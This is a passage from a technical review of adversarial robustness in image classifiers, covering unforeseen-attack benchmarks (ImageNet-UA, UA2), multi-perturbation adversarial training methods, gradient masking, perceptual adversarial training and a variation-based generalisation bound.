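| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

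Training against L∞ helps against every attack up to a perturbation size of 4. The mean score over held-out attacks triples, from 14.0 to 42.3, so some of the robustness gained from L∞ training is general. From 4 to 16, the score on L∞ keeps climbing, from 72.1 to 89.1, while the held-out mean falls by about five points. At 32, the held-out mean is down to 31.8, roughly the same as with the mildest training, though the score on L∞ is nearly twice as high and clean accuracy is 15 points lower. A developer who tested only against L∞ would have seen steady improvement and kept increasing the perturbation size up to 16.

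Some of the fall could come from lower clean accuracy, since a model that misreads unaltered pictures will misread altered ones too. That can't be the whole explanation, because L2 training costs just as much clean accuracy without a comparable fall:

| L2 training size | Clean accuracy | UAR on L∞ | UAR on L2 | Mean UAR, six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
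| 600 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| 1200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| 4800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The L2 sizes are large numbers because each picture has 150,528 values. Changing every value by about 6 on the 0–255 scale gives an L2 size of 2400. At the largest L2 training size, clean accuracy is lower than for any L∞-trained network, but the held-out mean is still close to its peak. Kang and colleagues conclude that strong L∞ training fits a network heavily to L∞ distortions and makes it less robust to other attacks.

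The two tables also show that a network's L∞ score reveals little about its robustness to the held-out attacks. The network trained at L∞ size 4 and the one trained at L2 size 1200 score almost the same on L∞, 72.1 and 72.9, but the L2-trained network scores 4.5 points higher on the held-out attacks.

L2 training raised the scores against every attack except Fog, even Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing like L2 changes. Its mean of 50.7 is still far below what training directly on an attack achieves, since the best UARs against individual attacks were all above 80 and often above 90. Training on L∞ and L2 together raised the mean only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with different random seeds and found only small deviations, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

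### The 2023 version of the benchmark

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt ImageNet-UA in a new version of the paper with the same title. The benchmark now has nineteen attacks outside the Lp limits, eighteen of them new. In each attack, a function uses a set of hidden variables to alter the image, and PGD searches for the values of those variables that do the most damage within a size limit. In the Wood attack, the variables control a pattern of concentric rings laid over the picture. Defenders have to let the attacker compute gradients and may not train on the test attacks.

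Eight core attacks determine the score: JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. The other eleven, Fog among them, are for developers who want to tune a defence without touching the test set. The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is simpler than the mean UAR:

UA2 = (1/8) × [Acc(A₁) + … + Acc(A₈)]

Each attack has a low, a medium and a high size, and the headline score, UA2, uses the medium one. UA2 isn't divided by ATA, so it doesn't require training reference models for the new attacks. But a UA2 of 14% doesn't show how much better a model could have done. It also isn't comparable to a mean UAR of 14, which is a percentage of the reference models' accuracy.

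Kang and colleagues' definition requires that a person would still recognise the altered image, so Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could. Four raters per picture each chose a label from a list or marked the picture as too corrupted, and the majority vote was used. Raters labelled 95.4% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and at least 90% of the altered ones for seven of the eight attacks. The exception was Glitch, which greys out the picture and shifts the colours in horizontal bands. Raters labelled 80.2% of the Glitch pictures correctly, and another 16% were marked corrupted or ambiguous. For most attacks, then, unrecognisable images cannot explain a classifier's near-zero accuracy.

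The search for the worst variables matters a great deal. Against versions of the attacks with random variables, an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 55.2%, more than the L2-trained network (43.2%) or the L∞-trained one (40.6%). After optimisation, the order reverses:

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | L∞-trained (8/255) | L2-trained (size 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
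| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| **UA2** | **1.6%** | **10.0%** | **13.9%** |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, as the 2019 version did, but the evidence that it generalises better is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Its lead here comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Without that attack, the L∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the L2-trained one 10.2%. L2 training may do better against JPEG because the attack's frequency transform roughly preserves the L2 size of a change but not its L∞ size, so L2 training may cover more of what the attack can do. On CIFAR-10, L2 training led by 45.8% to 41.5%, but it scored 51.2% against 51.5% for L∞ training when the networks trained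 on a far larger set of generated images and at smaller attack sizes.

In 2019, the held-out mean was still level at an L∞ training size of 8 and dropped only at 16 and 32. The 2023 table doesn't include those two sizes, so it can't show whether the drop recurs. In that table, a ResNet-50's UA2 rises from 6.4% at a training size of 2/255 to 7.9% at 4/255 and 10.0% at 8/255.

The choice of network affects UA2 more than the choice between L∞ and L2 training. After L∞ training at 4/255, UA2 is 7.9% for a ResNet-50, 22.3% for a larger and more modern convolutional network (ConvNeXt-base), and 25.8% for a vision transformer (ViT-base). The highest UA2 in the paper is 27.7%, for DINOv2, a large vision transformer that was not adversarially trained; its robustness comes from its pretraining.

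### How much weight the scores can bear

Several summary figures in the 2023 paper are inconsistent. One short table lists DINOv2 at 27.7% against L∞ changes with a UA2 of 27.2%, while the full results give 15.3% and 27.7%. The full results are more reliable, because the accuracies for the eight attacks average 27.7% and a separate appendix also gives 15.3% for L∞. The UA2 value seems to have been entered in the L∞ column of the short table. The ordinary ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 1.0% in one place and 1.6% in another, and ConvNeXt-V2-huge has 19.1% and 17.7%. The per-attack accuracies support 1.6% and 17.7%. None of these errors changes the ordering of the models much.

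A more serious problem is that PGD overstated DINOv2's accuracy against L∞ changes because it failed to find the ones that fool the model. When Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2 again with a stronger search from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that need no tuning by hand, its accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports similar results, with six unmodified DINOv2 models keeping between 0.3% and 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. UA2 also relies on PGD, applied to the hidden variables of each attack, so the top UA2 score could be too high for the same reason. AutoAttack can't check this because it works only within Lp limits.

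The ranking also depends on a finite list of attacks that people chose. Kaufmann and colleagues picked the eight core attacks for diversity and for their effect on models of different sizes. Without Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with coloured polygons, the winner would have been different. DINOv2 gets 46.2% against it and the L∞-trained ViT-base gets 8.1%, but over the other seven attacks the ViT-base averages 28.3% and DINOv2 25.1%.

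An average also doesn't measure robustness to an attacker who can choose among the attacks. The L2-trained ResNet-50 has a UA2 of 13.9%, but its accuracy against Kaleidoscope is 0.3%, so its union robustness over the eight attacks is at most 0.3%. DINOv2's union robustness is at most 14.2%, its accuracy against Snow. A developer who expects an attacker to look for the weakest point learns more from a model's lowest accuracy than from its mean.

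It is also unclear how unforeseen the core attacks are for a developer who tunes on the other eleven. Whirlpool, one of the eleven, twists the picture by moving its pixels, much as Elastic does, and Fog and Snow both cover the picture with weather. Doing well on Elastic after tuning on Whirlpool is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks than doing well on a new kind of attack. Deciding whether two attacks are of the same kind takes judgement, as it does with reward exploits.

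A larger list of attacks would help, but testing takes a lot of computing time. *Position* (2024) gives this as the reason that the benchmark scores only eight of its attacks, at three strengths. It also notes that there is little theory to predict which other attacks a defence will resist, given the ones it already resists. A high UA2 is therefore evidence about these eight attacks and perhaps about others like them.

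### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have tended to use the attacks but not the leaderboard, so there is no agreed current figure to compare with DINOv2's 27.7%. Dai and colleagues (2025) use the eight core attacks at medium strength, along with L2, L∞, spatial warps and recolouring, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their main measure is accuracy when the attacker can choose the worst attack, rather than average accuracy across attacks. They also fine-tune models on some of the core attacks to see how quickly a defence can adapt, which is a sensible experiment but makes those attacks part of the training. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses a different list of 23 kinds of change across six datasets, made up of L1, L2 and L∞ changes and common corruptions such as noise and blur.

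None of this recent work describes the problem as solved. Dai and colleagues still say that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attacks, and in September 2026 *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* described most defences as closely tied to one predefined threat and much weaker outside it.

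## Training against several attack families at once

When a network trained on one attack family fails against others, the simplest response is to train it on several. Researchers have done this since 2019, mostly with L∞, L2 and L1 changes. These networks resist the worst of the families they were trained on far better than networks trained on one family do. But they are somewhat less accurate against each family than a network trained on that family alone, and they gain much less against families left out of training.

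### Max, avg and multi steepest descent

Tramèr and Boneh proposed the two methods that later work uses as baselines. Suppose a developer wants resistance to both L∞ and L1 changes. Both methods run an L∞ attack and a separate L1 attack on each training image, which gives two altered versions of it. "Max" training then uses only the version with the higher loss, and "avg" training uses both and averages their losses. For n families with sets of allowed changes S₁ to Sₙ, the objectives are:

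max: min over θ of E [ max over i of ( max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

avg: min over θ of E [ (1/n) Σᵢ ( max over δ ∈ Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ) ]

If the L∞ version of an image has a loss of 0.2 and the L1 version a loss of 1.5, max training minimizes only the L1 loss, while avg training minimizes the mean of the two, 0.85. Max training therefore targets union robustness, while avg training targets average accuracy over the families, so a strong result on one family can make up for a weak result on another.

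The computation needed for both methods grows in proportion to the number of families. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used 10 attack steps for L∞ and 20 for L1, so generating the attacks took 30 gradient computations per image, compared with 10 for L∞ training. Avg training also updates the network on every altered version of each image. With their large CIFAR-10 network, this took more memory than the GPU had, so they halved the number of images per update and doubled the number of updates.

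Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that separate attacks are short-sighted. An L∞ attack searches only the L∞ set, although the network has to withstand the whole union. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single altered image and chooses the kind of step anew at each iteration:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
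2. For each norm, take the steepest step for that norm and project the result back inside that norm's limit.
3. Compute the loss of each candidate and keep the candidate with the highest.

As a formula, with vₚ for the steepest step in norm p and Πₚ for the projection onto its limit:

δₚ = Πₚ( δₜ + vₚ(δₜ) ) for each norm p

δₜ₊₁ = whichever δₚ gives the highest L(θ, x + δₚ, y)

On MNIST, with limits of 0.3 for L∞ and 10 for L1, an attack might so far have turned ten black pixels white. This reaches the L1 limit, so the L1 candidate can only move some of the change to other pixels. The L∞ candidate shifts every pixel by a small step and then caps each change at 0.3, which turns the ten white pixels dark grey. If the grey version has the higher loss, the attack continues from there. The final change always lies within at least one of the limits.

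Each MSD iteration computes one gradient, plus one loss per norm to compare the candidates. Maini and colleagues ran 50 MSD iterations for three norms on CIFAR-10, while their max training ran 40, 50 and 50 steps for the three separate attacks, or 140 gradients in all. The extra loss computations offset part of the reduction in computation.

### Gains and shortfalls on CIFAR-10

Training on L∞ and L1 together gave these results in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, with the single-family networks for comparison:

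| Trained against | L∞ | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, avg | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without a trade-off, the highest possible union accuracy is 66.2%. To reach it, a network would have to match the specialists' 71.0% against L∞ and 66.2% against L1, and the L1 attack would have to succeed on every image where the L∞ attack does. Max training falls five points short. Little of that shortfall comes from the attacker's freedom to choose, since the max network scores 62.5% against L1 alone and 61.1% against the union. For most images, both attacks succeed or both fail. The network is somewhat less robust than each specialist to the attack that specialist was trained against.

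For L∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts, the gain was larger and the shortfall was similar. Max training reached 65.7% accuracy on the union, compared with 8.7% for L∞ training alone and an attainable 71.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh's theorems show that a trade-off can be unavoidable for some data, but part of this one seems to come from the training method. The max and avg networks both classified 100% of their training images correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised images because they did not learn features that resist both attacks. They also point out that rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black pixels at its edges, so a program could send pictures with those pixels to the rotation-trained network and the rest to the L∞-trained one. This pair would have the best possible average accuracy over the two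 families, higher than the avg network's.

MSD did better than max training in Maini and colleagues' experiments, but its advantage is uncertain. At Tramèr and Boneh's attack sizes, MSD reached 63.2% accuracy on the union of L∞ and L1, two points more than max training. Maini and colleagues measured this without restarting the attacks from new random points because they understood that Tramèr and Boneh had not used restarts either. However, Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 20 restarts on CIFAR-10. Maini and colleagues estimate that restarts lower accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so the true difference could well be zero or negative.

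Their main experiment used a smaller network and three families, with limits of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1:

| Trained against | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, max | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, avg | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, MSD | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

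Here MSD is twelve points ahead of max training and only about three points behind the L∞ specialist on L∞ changes. Later measurements did not reproduce the lead over max training. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) lists results that Croce and Hein obtained in 2022 with the same kind of network and almost the same limits, over five training runs each. Max training scored 44.0% on the union, MSD 43.9% and avg training 40.1%, with a spread of less than one point between runs. The large gap in 2020 probably arose because max training was hard to tune. Maini and colleagues had to shrink the L2 limit during max and avg training to get good results from either.

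### Gradient masking on MNIST

On MNIST, training against three attack families at once failed in a way that was not visible in the training loss. Tramèr and Boneh's max network scored 52.4% against the union of the three families, and their avg network scored 49.9%. The L2-trained network, the weakest of the three trained on a single family, scored 71.8% against that family, so the same score was attainable on the union.

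The threshold filters that L∞ training produces on MNIST account for much of this. An L1 or L2 attacker can brighten a few black pixels past the threshold, which changes a filter's output sharply. But below the threshold the output is constant, so its gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to find which pixels to brighten. Researchers call it gradient masking when damaging changes exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

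Attacks that ignore the gradient can still find those changes. The Boundary Attack, for example, uses only the label that the network returns. Tramèr and Boneh ran it next to PGD, both with an L2 limit of 2:

| Trained against | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under the Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 only | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| L∞ only | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| All three, avg | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| All three, max | 75.7% | 59.7% |

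PGD is the stronger attack against the L2-trained network, as expected of a method with more information, but the weaker one against the other networks. Testing with PGD alone would make the L∞-trained network look more resistant to L2 changes than the network trained on them.

Because the training attack was itself PGD, the thresholds also lowered the training loss. L∞ changes cannot cross the thresholds, so the lower loss against them reflected real robustness. The loss against L1 and L2 changes fell too, but because PGD could no longer find the harmful ones. Tramèr and Boneh note that the L2-trained network would have reached a lower training loss had it learned the same thresholds. The solution it found instead was much more robust to other attacks. Networks trained with the max and avg methods, which also had to resist L∞ changes, did learn the thresholds. Until then, a low loss against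 a strong gradient-based attack had seemed good evidence of real robustness.

Maini and colleagues found the same problem and measured how unreliable it made training. They trained many networks with different step sizes and tested each with gradient-based attacks and one gradient-free attack. Max training passed 40% union accuracy in only about a tenth of runs, and avg training was even more sensitive to step size. MSD passed 50% in around 40% of runs. Nearly all of the networks scored above 50% when tested with only gradient-based attacks. After tuning, and against a larger set of attacks with ten restarts, union accuracy was 58.4% for MSD, 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg.

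They had to stop max training after four passes through the data to get even those results, because longer training shifted the network towards L∞ robustness. With MSD, they could correct such an imbalance by changing the relative step sizes of the three norms. Changing the step sizes reduced the number of threshold filters, although they found no consistent relation between the number of filters and final accuracy.

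The MNIST thresholds depend on pictures that are almost entirely black and white, but a training attack can give misleading results on other datasets too. On CIFAR-10, the network that Maini and colleagues trained against L1 attacks kept 69.1% accuracy against the L1 version of PGD but 8.4% against a gradient-free attack within the same limit.

### Attacks that combine two families

Union robustness assumes that the attacker picks one family for each image. Nothing stops a real attacker from using two on the same image, for instance by rotating it slightly and then adding faint noise. To compare such an attack fairly with the union, Tramèr and Boneh split a single budget. The attacker spends a share β of the first family's limit and the remaining 1 − β of the second's. With β at one half, a limit of 30 degrees, 3 pixels and 4/255 becomes a rotation of at most 15 degrees, a shift of at most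 1.5 pixels and an L∞ change of at most 2/255. They tested the max networks against the union and against these mixtures:

| Dataset | Families | Union | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ with L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Attacks that mix L∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts lower the networks' accuracy by 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, even though the networks trained on both families. Attacks that mix L∞ with L1 lower it by three points, which Tramèr and Boneh treat as no real difference.

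They had predicted this pattern from linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of the input values weighted by w. An L∞ attacker can lower the score by at most A = ε∞ · Σ|w|. An L1 attacker can lower it by at most B = ε₁ · max|w|, because the best L1 attack changes only the input value with the largest absolute weight. A mixture lowers it by at most βA + (1 − β)B, which never exceeds the larger of A and B. So if neither pure attack can change the classification, no mixture can. Neural networks behave almost linearly close to a given image, so the same should roughly hold for them.

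Rotations do not follow this rule, because a smaller rotation need not do proportionally less damage. If half the permitted rotation already does most of the harm, the attacker can use the other half of the budget for noise and lose little of the rotation's effect. For their toy problem and a linear classifier that relies most on the strong feature, Tramèr and Boneh prove that mixtures of L∞ changes with rotations and shifts are strictly stronger than the union.

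### RAMP and Generalist++

Later methods mainly aim to train on several families with less compute and less loss of robustness. E-AT (Croce and Hein, 2022) picks either an L1 or an L∞ attack at random instead of running both, so it takes about as much compute as training on one family. Its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.4%, between those of avg and max training.

Jiang and Singh start from an observation about fine-tuning. When they took an L∞-trained network and trained it on L1 attacks for a single pass through the data, it lost much of its resistance to L∞ changes. Their method, RAMP, tries to hold on to it. For each image they run both attacks. Where the network still classifies the L∞ version correctly, they add a penalty for any difference between the class probabilities it gives for the L1 version and for the L∞ version. The total loss is

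L = L_max + λ · L_KL

where L_max is the max-training loss over the two families, L_KL is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. RAMP also mixes in ordinary training. After each pass it compares the change that training on unaltered images would make to each layer with the change that adversarial training makes, and uses the ordinary one only where the two point in broadly the same direction.

When Jiang and Singh trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, RAMP reached 44.6% accuracy on the union of three attack families. Max training reached 44.0%, with a spread of 0.7 points between runs, and RAMP with a different λ also reached 44.0%. RAMP's clearer advantages over max training are speed and clean accuracy. On one GPU, a pass through the data took 78 seconds for E-AT, 157 for RAMP and 219 for max training with three attacks. At the λ that tied with max training, RAMP classified 82.1% of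 unaltered images correctly, against 80.4% for max training.

RAMP's highest figures, 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, come from fine-tuning much larger networks that others had already trained against L∞ changes, with extra data for CIFAR-10. E-AT reached 51.6% and 23.4% from the same starting points. On ImageNet, RAMP's gain of nearly six points came with a loss of 2.4 points on unaltered images.

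*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) divides training among copies of one network. One copy trains only against L∞ changes and another only against L2 changes, while a third network keeps a running average of their parameters. After a warm-up of 75 of the 120 passes through the data, training regularly resets both copies to that average so that they do not drift too far apart. The averaged network is the final model and is no larger than either copy, but every batch still needs one attack and one update per copy.

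Their results need care, because what they call union robustness is the mean of the L∞ and L2 accuracies. The true union figure can't be higher than the lower of the two. All of these numbers are for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Method | L∞ | L2 | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MSD | 46.08% | 58.97% | 52.53% |
| ResNet-18 | RAMP | 48.32% | 55.57% | 51.95% |
| ResNet-18 | Generalist++ | 46.24% | 65.09% | 55.67% |
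| WRN-32-10 | MSD | 46.65% | 67.12% | 56.89% |
| WRN-32-10 | RAMP | 50.00% | 58.92% | 54.46% |
| WRN-32-10 | Generalist++ | 53.29% | 68.07% | 60.68% |

On the smaller network, Generalist++'s three-point lead over MSD comes almost entirely from L2. Its union accuracy there is at most 46.24%, so it may be no better than MSD against an attacker who can choose between the two families, and RAMP may be better than both. On the larger network, Generalist++ leads on both families, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement. Wang and colleagues did not train against L1 changes in these comparisons, so their results don't cover the pair of families that caused the most trouble in 2019.

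### Families outside the training list

E-AT never trains on L2 attacks, yet it reached 67.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L2 changes of up to 0.5, slightly more than max training reached with L2 attacks included. When Maini and colleagues removed L2 attacks from MSD training on MNIST, accuracy against L2 changes fell by only two points, but they tested this only with PGD, which gradient masking defeats on MNIST.

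The argument about mixtures explains why a model trained against L1 and L∞ attacks needs almost no extra training to resist L2 attacks. An L2 attacker limited to changes of size ε₂ can lower a linear classifier's score by at most ε₂ · √(Σw²). The sum of the squared weights is never larger than the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so if ε₂ is no larger than √(ε₁ · ε∞), an L2 attack can do no more damage than the stronger of the L1 and L∞ attacks. With ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, √(ε₁ · ε∞) is about 0.61, so L2 changes of up to 0.5 fall within this limit.

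With the L2 limit raised to 1.5, far outside the bound, E-AT's accuracy against L2 changes was 25.5%, compared with 35.7% for max training and 37.2% for RAMP. Both tests use the same attack family and differ only in the size of the changes allowed. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026) found the same dependence on size in single-family training.

Attack families that do not lie between the trained ones are a harder test. Jiang and Singh ran six of them against larger CIFAR-10 networks: changes to at most nine pixels, Fog, Snow, Gabor, Elastic and JPEG.

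| Trained against | Mean over the six | Worst of the six for each image |
|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 46.9% | 12.8% |
| L2 only | 47.5% | 16.2% |
| L∞ only | 46.2% | 19.1% |
| L1 and L∞, E-AT | 49.4% | 21.9% |
| L1, L2 and L∞, max | 49.6% | 24.4% |
| L1 and L∞, RAMP | 50.9% | 26.1% |

Training on several families helps here, and it helps more against an attacker who can choose among the attacks than it does on average. The average gain comes from JPEG, against which the max-trained network had 55.7% accuracy, compared with 33.4% for the L∞-trained network. Over the other five attacks, the max-trained network averaged 48.4% and the L∞-trained network 48.7%. Adding families can also reduce the robustness gained from training on one of them. When the attacker could change nine pixels, the L1-trained network had 79.0% accuracy, while the max-trained network had 56.2%, about the same as the L∞-trained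 one.

Kang and colleagues found a similar result on ImageNet. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training raised the mean UAR over the held-out attacks by only 0.2 but roughly doubled the computation, because it ran two attacks per image. Maini and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and compression, where no attacker searches for the worst case. The L2-trained network scored 82.7%, ahead of avg training (76.8%), MSD (74.2%) and max training (70.8%).

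Kaufmann and colleagues report a far larger gain on the CIFAR-10 version of their benchmark, where a method that Madaan and others introduced in 2021 raised UA2 from 21.4% to 51.1%. The method uses a second network that learns what noise to add to the training images so that the classifier becomes more robust to several attack families. The 21.4% baseline is questionable, because ordinary L∞ and L2 training score 20 to 24 points higher in the same paper. The baseline network was evidently not comparable to those two, and a difference in architecture, training recipe or attack size could account for the gap. The noise generator scored five to ten points above the ordinary L∞ and L2 networks, but L∞ and L2 networks trained on a much larger set of generated images matched it at about 51%.

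## Training methods meant to cover attacks nobody has listed

Training on a family of attacks helps mostly against that family and its close relatives, and developers can only train on families that someone has already described. Some researchers have therefore looked for methods that don't need a list of attacks. They have trained networks on a single threat broad enough to contain most others, penalised large changes in a network's internal features under attack, or relied on varied data and pretraining.

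### Perceptual adversarial training

In most attack families, a person hardly notices the change to the image. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training against all such changes at once, which required a measure of how different two images look to a person. Pixel distances measure this poorly, because shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel makes a large L2 change that nobody sees.

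They chose a measure called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the effects of two images inside a trained image classifier:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on.
2. At every position in a layer, rescale the activations so that together they have an L2 length of 1. Then divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
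3. Join the results from all layers into one long vector, φ(x), and take the straight-line distance between the two vectors.

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

To check the measure, they showed people pairs of images for a second each and asked whether the two were the same, repeating this for seven attacks at three sizes. With activations from AlexNet, an older image classifier, the share of people who answered "different" correlated at 0.94 with the average distance. That figure compares averages over whole attacks, so it is weaker evidence about any individual picture.

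Perceptual adversarial training uses the same min-max objective as before, with LPIPS as the limit:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner search is harder than for L∞ because the limit depends on a neural network and images can't easily be projected back inside it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore let the attacker exceed the limit but penalize it in proportion to the excess. To save computation, their training attack doesn't tune the penalty for each image or correct the final result, so some training images lie outside the limit. The distance can be computed by a separate AlexNet or by the classifier being trained, and in the second case the measure changes during training.

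They tested these networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five families, none of which perceptual training had used:

| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warps | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |
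| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% |

Union accuracy rises from 12.3% with L2 training to 32.5% with perceptual training. The L2-trained network does about as well as the perceptually trained ones on L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks, so the whole gain comes from warps and recolouring, the two attack families that pixel distances describe worst.

On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with AlexNet features reached 27.8% accuracy against the union of four attack families. Max training on the same four families reached 21.4% and took about four times as long. However, the perceptually trained network classified only 71.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0% for the max-trained one. Perceptual training with the network's own features kept 82.4% accuracy on unaltered images, but its union accuracy of 21.9% was no real improvement on max training.

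Perceptual training also leaves two gaps. The strongest perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues built reduces their best ImageNet network to 2.4% accuracy. The threat model also covers only changes that people don't notice, so it excludes a bright sticker in the corner of a picture, even though nobody would relabel the picture because of it.

### Did perceptual training see the test in advance?

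Dai and colleagues objected in 2022 that the perceptual attack is the strongest in the test and contains a large part of the others. Their definition compares what the training and test attacks allow, so under it these tests come closer to foreseen attacks. Under Kang and colleagues' looser definition, the five families still count as unforeseen, because perceptual training never used them.

Laidlaw and colleagues' measurements partly support the objection. Nearly every image that an L2 attack or a warp could make the network misclassify was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. They offered this to explain why the method works. It shows that the vulnerable images overlap, but not quite that one set of changes contains another.

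Even so, containment only partly explains the result. A network that resisted every change within the perceptual limit would also resist any attack family inside that limit, but these networks don't resist every such change. The AlexNet version on CIFAR-10, trained at a limit of 1, keeps 9.8% accuracy against the strongest perceptual attack at a limit of 0.5. For families inside that smaller limit, containment therefore guarantees no more than 9.8% accuracy. Any accuracy above that is an experimental finding about those particular attacks.

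The size of the training limit also matters a great deal. Dai and colleagues also list a network trained perceptually at a limit of 0.5 instead of 1. It keeps 86.6% clean accuracy, but its accuracy against warps is 5.8% and its union accuracy is 2.1%, barely above the 1.0% of an ordinary L∞-trained network of the same design. Even with the right distance measure, a developer still had to guess how far attackers would go.

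### Variation and a bound on the loss from unknown attacks

Dai and colleagues took a different route, starting from the question of when robustness to a known threat should carry over to a larger, unknown one. They split a classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top part g, which turns those numbers into scores for the classes. An attacker can exploit features that move a lot under permitted changes. Dai and colleagues measure this movement with a quantity that they call variation:

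V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

N(x) is the set of images the attacker may make from x. V is the largest distance between the features of any two images in N(x), averaged over all images x. V does not depend on the correct labels.

Let S be the known set of changes, T a larger set that contains S, and L_S and L_T the average worst-case losses on each. The bound is:

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

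Here σ is the most that g's output can change for each unit of change in the features, and ρ is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in g's output. The most damaging version of an image in T and any version of it in S both lie in T, so on average their features are at most V(h, T) apart. Their outputs from g are then at most σV(h, T) apart on average, so the average loss on the first version exceeds the average loss on the second by at most ρσV(h, T). If ρ is 1, σ is 2 and V(h, T) is 0.3, a network with a loss of 0.9 under the known attack has a loss of at most 1.5 under the unknown one.

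The trouble is that computing V(h, T) requires knowing T. A developer can only measure V(h, S). To get from one to the other, Dai and colleagues use an expansion function s, an increasing function that meets three conditions:

- s(v) is never smaller than v.
- s(v) shrinks to 0 as v does.
- s(V(h, S)) ≥ V(h, T) for every feature extractor that the network design allows.

If such a function exists, the bound becomes:

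L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · s(V(h, S))

The developer can now lower the right-hand side without knowing what T contains, because a smaller V(h, S) always means a smaller s(V(h, S)).

For example, suppose the feature extractor is linear, with h(x) = Wx for some matrix W. The known attack allows L2 changes of up to 0.5, and the unknown one allows L2 changes of up to 1. The unknown attack doubles the maximum distance between two permitted images, and so between their features, whatever W is. The expansion function is therefore s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists when the unknown attack adds a different Lp limit to the known one, provided that W doesn't stretch some directions far more than others.

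### When the bound tells a developer nothing

The bound gives no guarantee if no expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues' example is a developer who trains only on unaltered images. The set S then contains only the image itself, so V(h, S) is 0 for every network, while V(h, T) can be large. An expansion function must be 0 at 0, so none can bound V(h, T) in this case.

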